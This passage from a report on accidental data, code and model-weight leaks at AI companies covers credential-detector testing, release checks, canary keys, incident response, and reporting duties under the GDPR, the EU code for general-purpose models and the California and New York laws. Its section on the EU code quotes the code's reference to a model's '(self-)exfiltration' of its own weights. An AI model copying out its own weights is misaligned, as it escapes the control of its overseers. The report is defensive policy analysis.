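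Suppose a test has 1,000 samples, including 150 credentials, and a detector flags 120 of the credentials and 30 harmless samples. Its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is (120 × 820 − 30 × 30) / (150 × 850), or about 0.76. Its accuracy is much higher, at 94 per cent, but a program that flagged nothing would be 85 per cent accurate on the same test.

The researchers first tested the detectors with all the duplicates included. They then kept one copy of each exact duplicate, and finally tested only on samples that had no exact or near duplicate:

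| Detector | All duplicates | One copy of each | Unique test samples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT, fully retrained | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GraphCodeBERT, with a small added classifier | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| LSTM | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

GraphCodeBERT is a model that other researchers had already trained on a large amount of code. The LSTM is an older kind of neural network for sequences, and a random forest combines the predictions of many simple decision trees.

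The LSTM's fall from 0.92 to 0.77 means that it missed 21 of every 100 credentials in unfamiliar code, compared with 6 in the original test. The random forest went from missing 14 to missing 44. A company choosing between the two by their original scores would have seen little difference, although the random forest missed more than twice as many credentials in unfamiliar code.

Some duplication is realistic, because a company's engineers will copy popular code that the detector has seen before. But they will also write new code, and the first test is weak evidence of how well a detector will work on it.

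Even the lower scores may be too optimistic. SecretBench contains only strings that two pattern scanners had flagged, so it can't measure how many credentials both miss. Real credentials were also unusually common in the test, at 13 per cent of samples. In Demir and colleagues' search of websites, fewer than one in 1,000 flagged strings were working keys. If one string in 1,000 were a real credential, the detector in the worked example would raise about 35 false alarms per 1,000 strings and miss the real credential one time in five.

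### Checking the package

An allowlist of individual files would have kept the script out of the engineer's package unless she had listed it. An allowlist of whole folders might have included it.

A program can help prevent leaks by comparing the files in each new package with those in the last release, and blocking the package if it contains an unexpected file or has grown too much. If version 2.1.87 of Claude Code had no source map, as seems likely, this comparison would have shown a new file of nearly 60 megabytes in 2.1.88. The comparison should include file sizes as well as names, because a source map embedded in an existing file would change only that file's size.

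Comparing a release with the previous one can't catch a mistake that was already there, so someone has to inspect the first release thoroughly. The comparison also becomes less useful if every release adds dozens of files, because reviewers will get used to approving them. A fixed ban on source maps avoids both problems, but it covers only that type of file.

### A second person's approval

Some actions, such as opening a data store to an outside partner or moving a model's weights, are too unusual for a fixed rule. A company can require a second person to approve them, and its software should refuse to act without that approval. A second approver might have stopped the Meta employee who followed a bad answer from an AI agent and exposed data to colleagues. A reviewer might also have questioned the 2051 expiry date on Microsoft's signed link.

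The value of a second person's approval depends on how carefully they check. Suppose an approver catches nine in ten of the mistakes in requests she examines properly. If she examines only one request in five and approves the rest unread, she catches 18 mistakes in 100. Fewer requests would help, so the company should require approval only for actions it can't easily reverse.

The same screen can mislead both the person requesting a change and the approver, for example if it wrongly labels a folder "private". The request should therefore show the actual effect of the change, for instance by listing the files that a stranger could open afterwards.

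### Scanning one's own systems from outside

A company can check what strangers can read by running a program from an outside network, without logging in. The program requests the company's files, tries to connect to its databases and searches public code for its keys. Such a scan would probably have revealed DeepSeek's open database.

Scanning from outside can shorten an exposure but not prevent it. If data stores become public at random times, a weekly scan will find them after an average of three and a half days. If a stranger has a 1 per cent chance of finding a store each day, the chance that one finds it before the scan is between 3 and 4 per cent.

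The scan covers only what the company knows to look for, and the engineer might have put her script in a personal repository that her employer has never heard of. Wiz recommends treating employees' public code as part of what a company must protect. It suggests that new staff create a work GitHub account that does not reveal their employer, and keep personal projects elsewhere. Hiding the employer's name makes it harder for thieves to find the company's keys, but also for a well-meaning researcher to know whom to warn.

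Outsiders often find a leak before its owner does, but their warnings help only if someone reads them. Almost half of Wiz's warnings to AI companies never arrived or got no response. Wiz said many of the companies had no official channel for such reports, didn't reply or didn't fix the problem.

A company may revoke a key without replying, so this figure doesn't mean that nearly half the leaks stayed open. Wiz also did not say how many warnings it sent, so a few companies with many leaks could account for much of the non-response. Even so, a monitored address for security reports costs very little, and companies this well funded might have been expected to have one.

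### Planted credentials

A company can also plant false credentials among its real data, like the bait that HD Moore's team put in its prompts to AI services. For example, it could put a key to an empty Amazon account in the folder of transcripts. No employee has a reason to use that key, so an attempt to log in with it probably means someone has read the folder.

The alarm comes from the service that receives the key, not from the store, so it would have helped owners whose stores were open for months without detailed access logs.

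However, a planted key detects only readers who try it. A competitor who wants the transcripts may ignore it, and a crawler may copy the whole folder for a training set without trying the key. An experienced thief may suspect a trap and not use it.

For a store that holds large model weights, limits on outgoing traffic can also give staff time to notice a copy in progress.

### Responding to a leaked credential

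If the engineer's database key becomes public, the company should rotate it before trying to delete the script.

Some services allow two keys to work at once, so staff can create a new key, move every program to it and then revoke the old one without an outage. But if the exposed key opens medical records, leaving it active for even a few hours may be riskier than an outage. The decision is much easier if staff already have a list of the programs that use each key.

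The company then has to find out how the key was used while it was public. The most urgent check is whether someone used it to create another account or key, because rotating the leaked key would not remove either one. If the key gave permission to change files, staff should also compare those files with a copy from before the leak.

### Closing a store and reading its logs

The company should immediately end public access to the exposed transcripts and save any logs before they expire. It should also record the old settings, because staff will need them to work out which files were readable and for how long.

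Logging remains useful after the store is closed. If the company records failed requests, it may see people or programs still trying the old address, which suggests they knew about the files. These records won't identify someone who took a full copy and has no reason to come back.

The company should also ask search engines and web archives to remove any copies they hold. Then it has to decide whom to tell, usually without knowing whether anyone read the files. If the logs don't cover the whole time the files were exposed, it is safer to assume that someone did.

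### Takedowns, retraining and copies that remain

The owner of leaked source code can ask websites to remove copies, but an overly broad request can also remove projects that don't contain the leaked code, as Anthropic's did. A takedown mainly reduces the number of casual readers. Competitors and attackers may already have the code, so the owner should also rotate any keys in it, fix weaknesses that readers can now see, and replace defences that relied on secrecy.

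If private text ends up in a training set, the developer can delete it from the stored dataset and tell others who use the same data. The developer can also filter a known passage out of the model's answers, but is unlikely to retrain a large model unless the harm is serious or affects many people.

A developer whose model weights leak has the fewest options. Removing the weights from popular websites makes them harder to find, but people can keep sharing private copies. The developer can warn people the model puts at risk, such as software makers whose products have weaknesses it can find, and help them prepare. If the model was trained on private records, the developer may also need to warn the people in those records.

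After any public leak, some copies may survive whatever the owner does. The owner can still reduce what someone can do with them, for example by replacing a patient's account number or changing a product plan that competitors have read.

### The GDPR's 72-hour rule

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers accidental disclosure of personal data as well as theft. An organisation must notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people (quoted in LexBlog, 2025). If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected.

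The insurer's transcripts would qualify because they contain names and illnesses. The company can't wait for proof that a stranger read them before reporting the breach. But the 72 hours start only when it becomes aware of the breach, so a company that never receives a researcher's warning may not know it has anything to report.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only when a breach is likely to result in a high risk. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* reports that the European Parliament listed the proposal as awaiting a committee decision, with its latest amendments recorded on 27 July 2026. If it becomes law, organisations will no longer have to notify the authority of breaches that pose a lower risk. The authority would receive fewer reports of trivial breaches, but organisations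 would have more discretion to decide that their own breaches need not be reported.

### The Italian case against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, tried to enforce the duty to notify after the ChatGPT fault of 20 March 2023, in which some users saw other people's data. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the decision against OpenAI, states that the investigation began with press reports. The Garante fined the company €15 million for several violations, including failing to notify it of the breach. The other violations concerned the legal basis for training, the privacy notice, age checks and an information campaign the Garante had earlier ordered.

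OpenAI challenged the decision, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled it on jurisdictional grounds. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main or single establishment in the EU deals with the authority of the country where that establishment is. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings. The court held that the Garante had started the case lawfully but should then have transferred it to Ireland.

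The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, and that only cases about continuing violations had to be transferred. It cited a European Data Protection Board opinion that such transfers "mainly" concern continuing violations. The court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only", and that the test was whether an authority had reached a final decision before the company's establishment changed.

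The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI should have reported the fault to the Garante, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* points out. The annulment doesn't show that OpenAI complied, but the fine is no longer a precedent for the view that it didn't. In its subtitle, Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts one fine over generative AI and none that survived.

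### The EU code for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, whether or not personal data are involved. The European AI Office's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", within five days of learning that their model was involved.

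It is less clear whether this covers an accident. The code defines exfiltration as access to weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by the model itself or an "unauthorised actor". If an authorised engineer moves a checkpoint to a public container by mistake, no unauthorised actor has made the transfer. A stranger who then downloads the checkpoint is an unauthorised actor, but by then it is no longer in secure storage. If nobody downloads it, the case for reporting is weaker still.

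Other parts of the code support a broader reading. It lists "model leakage/theft" as an example of exfiltration, and its definition of insider threats includes "accidental model leakage". A cautious developer would report the engineer's mistake, but one that wanted to stay silent could argue that the code doesn't require a report. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes more generally that the code doesn't settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

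### California and New York

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their exfiltration, counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

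The law also sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if they already count as critical safety incidents. If a developer loses a dangerous model's weights and fears that someone will soon use them, it does not have to report the loss under the weights provision until someone has been hurt.

New York's first version of the RAISE Act was broader. The text published by the New York State Senate listed "inadvertent release" of a frontier model's weights among reportable safety incidents if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even when no one had been injured.

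The final law omits those words. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amending bill, replaces the whole article and uses California's definition, including the requirement of death or bodily injury. It gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

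Both states also require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, including by their own staff. In New York, a developer that fails to follow its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An accidental release could therefore break the law without triggering a duty to report it, and the state would then depend on the press or a whistleblower to find out.

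### Leaks that no duty covers

Under these four sets of rules, a developer can leak a great deal of data without having to tell anyone. Contracts and other laws, such as the US rules on health records, may add duties in particular cases.

| What becomes public by accident | Is there a duty to report it? |
|---|---|
| Conversations or training files with personal data | Yes, under the GDPR, if it applies and the breach poses a risk to people |
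| A key that opens personal data | Probably, under the GDPR, unless the owner can show that a risk is unlikely |
| A key that only lets strangers query a model | Usually not |
| Source code, product plans or training methods without personal data | Usually not |
| A frontier model's weights, with no one injured | Not under the weights provisions in California or New York, and unclear under the EU code |
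| A smaller model's weights | Usually not, unless they can disclose personal data |

Anthropic's release of the Claude Code source belongs in the fourth row, if the company is right that the source contained no customer data. The public learned of the release because an outsider found the file and announced it. The same mistake in a package with few users might never have become known.

California encourages developers to report critical incidents with smaller models but doesn't require it. A developer therefore doesn't have to report a leak of a small model's weights that injures no one, even if the model is specialized for a dangerous purpose.

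Some people may also not be warned even when someone had a duty to report. If a clinic publishes patients' names by mistake, it must report the breach where the GDPR applies. But a developer whose crawler copied the page has not had a breach of its own, and may not know that its training set contains the names.

Reports to California and New York will add little to the public record of individual accidents, because both states exempt them from public-records laws. The states will publish only anonymised, combined information, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York.
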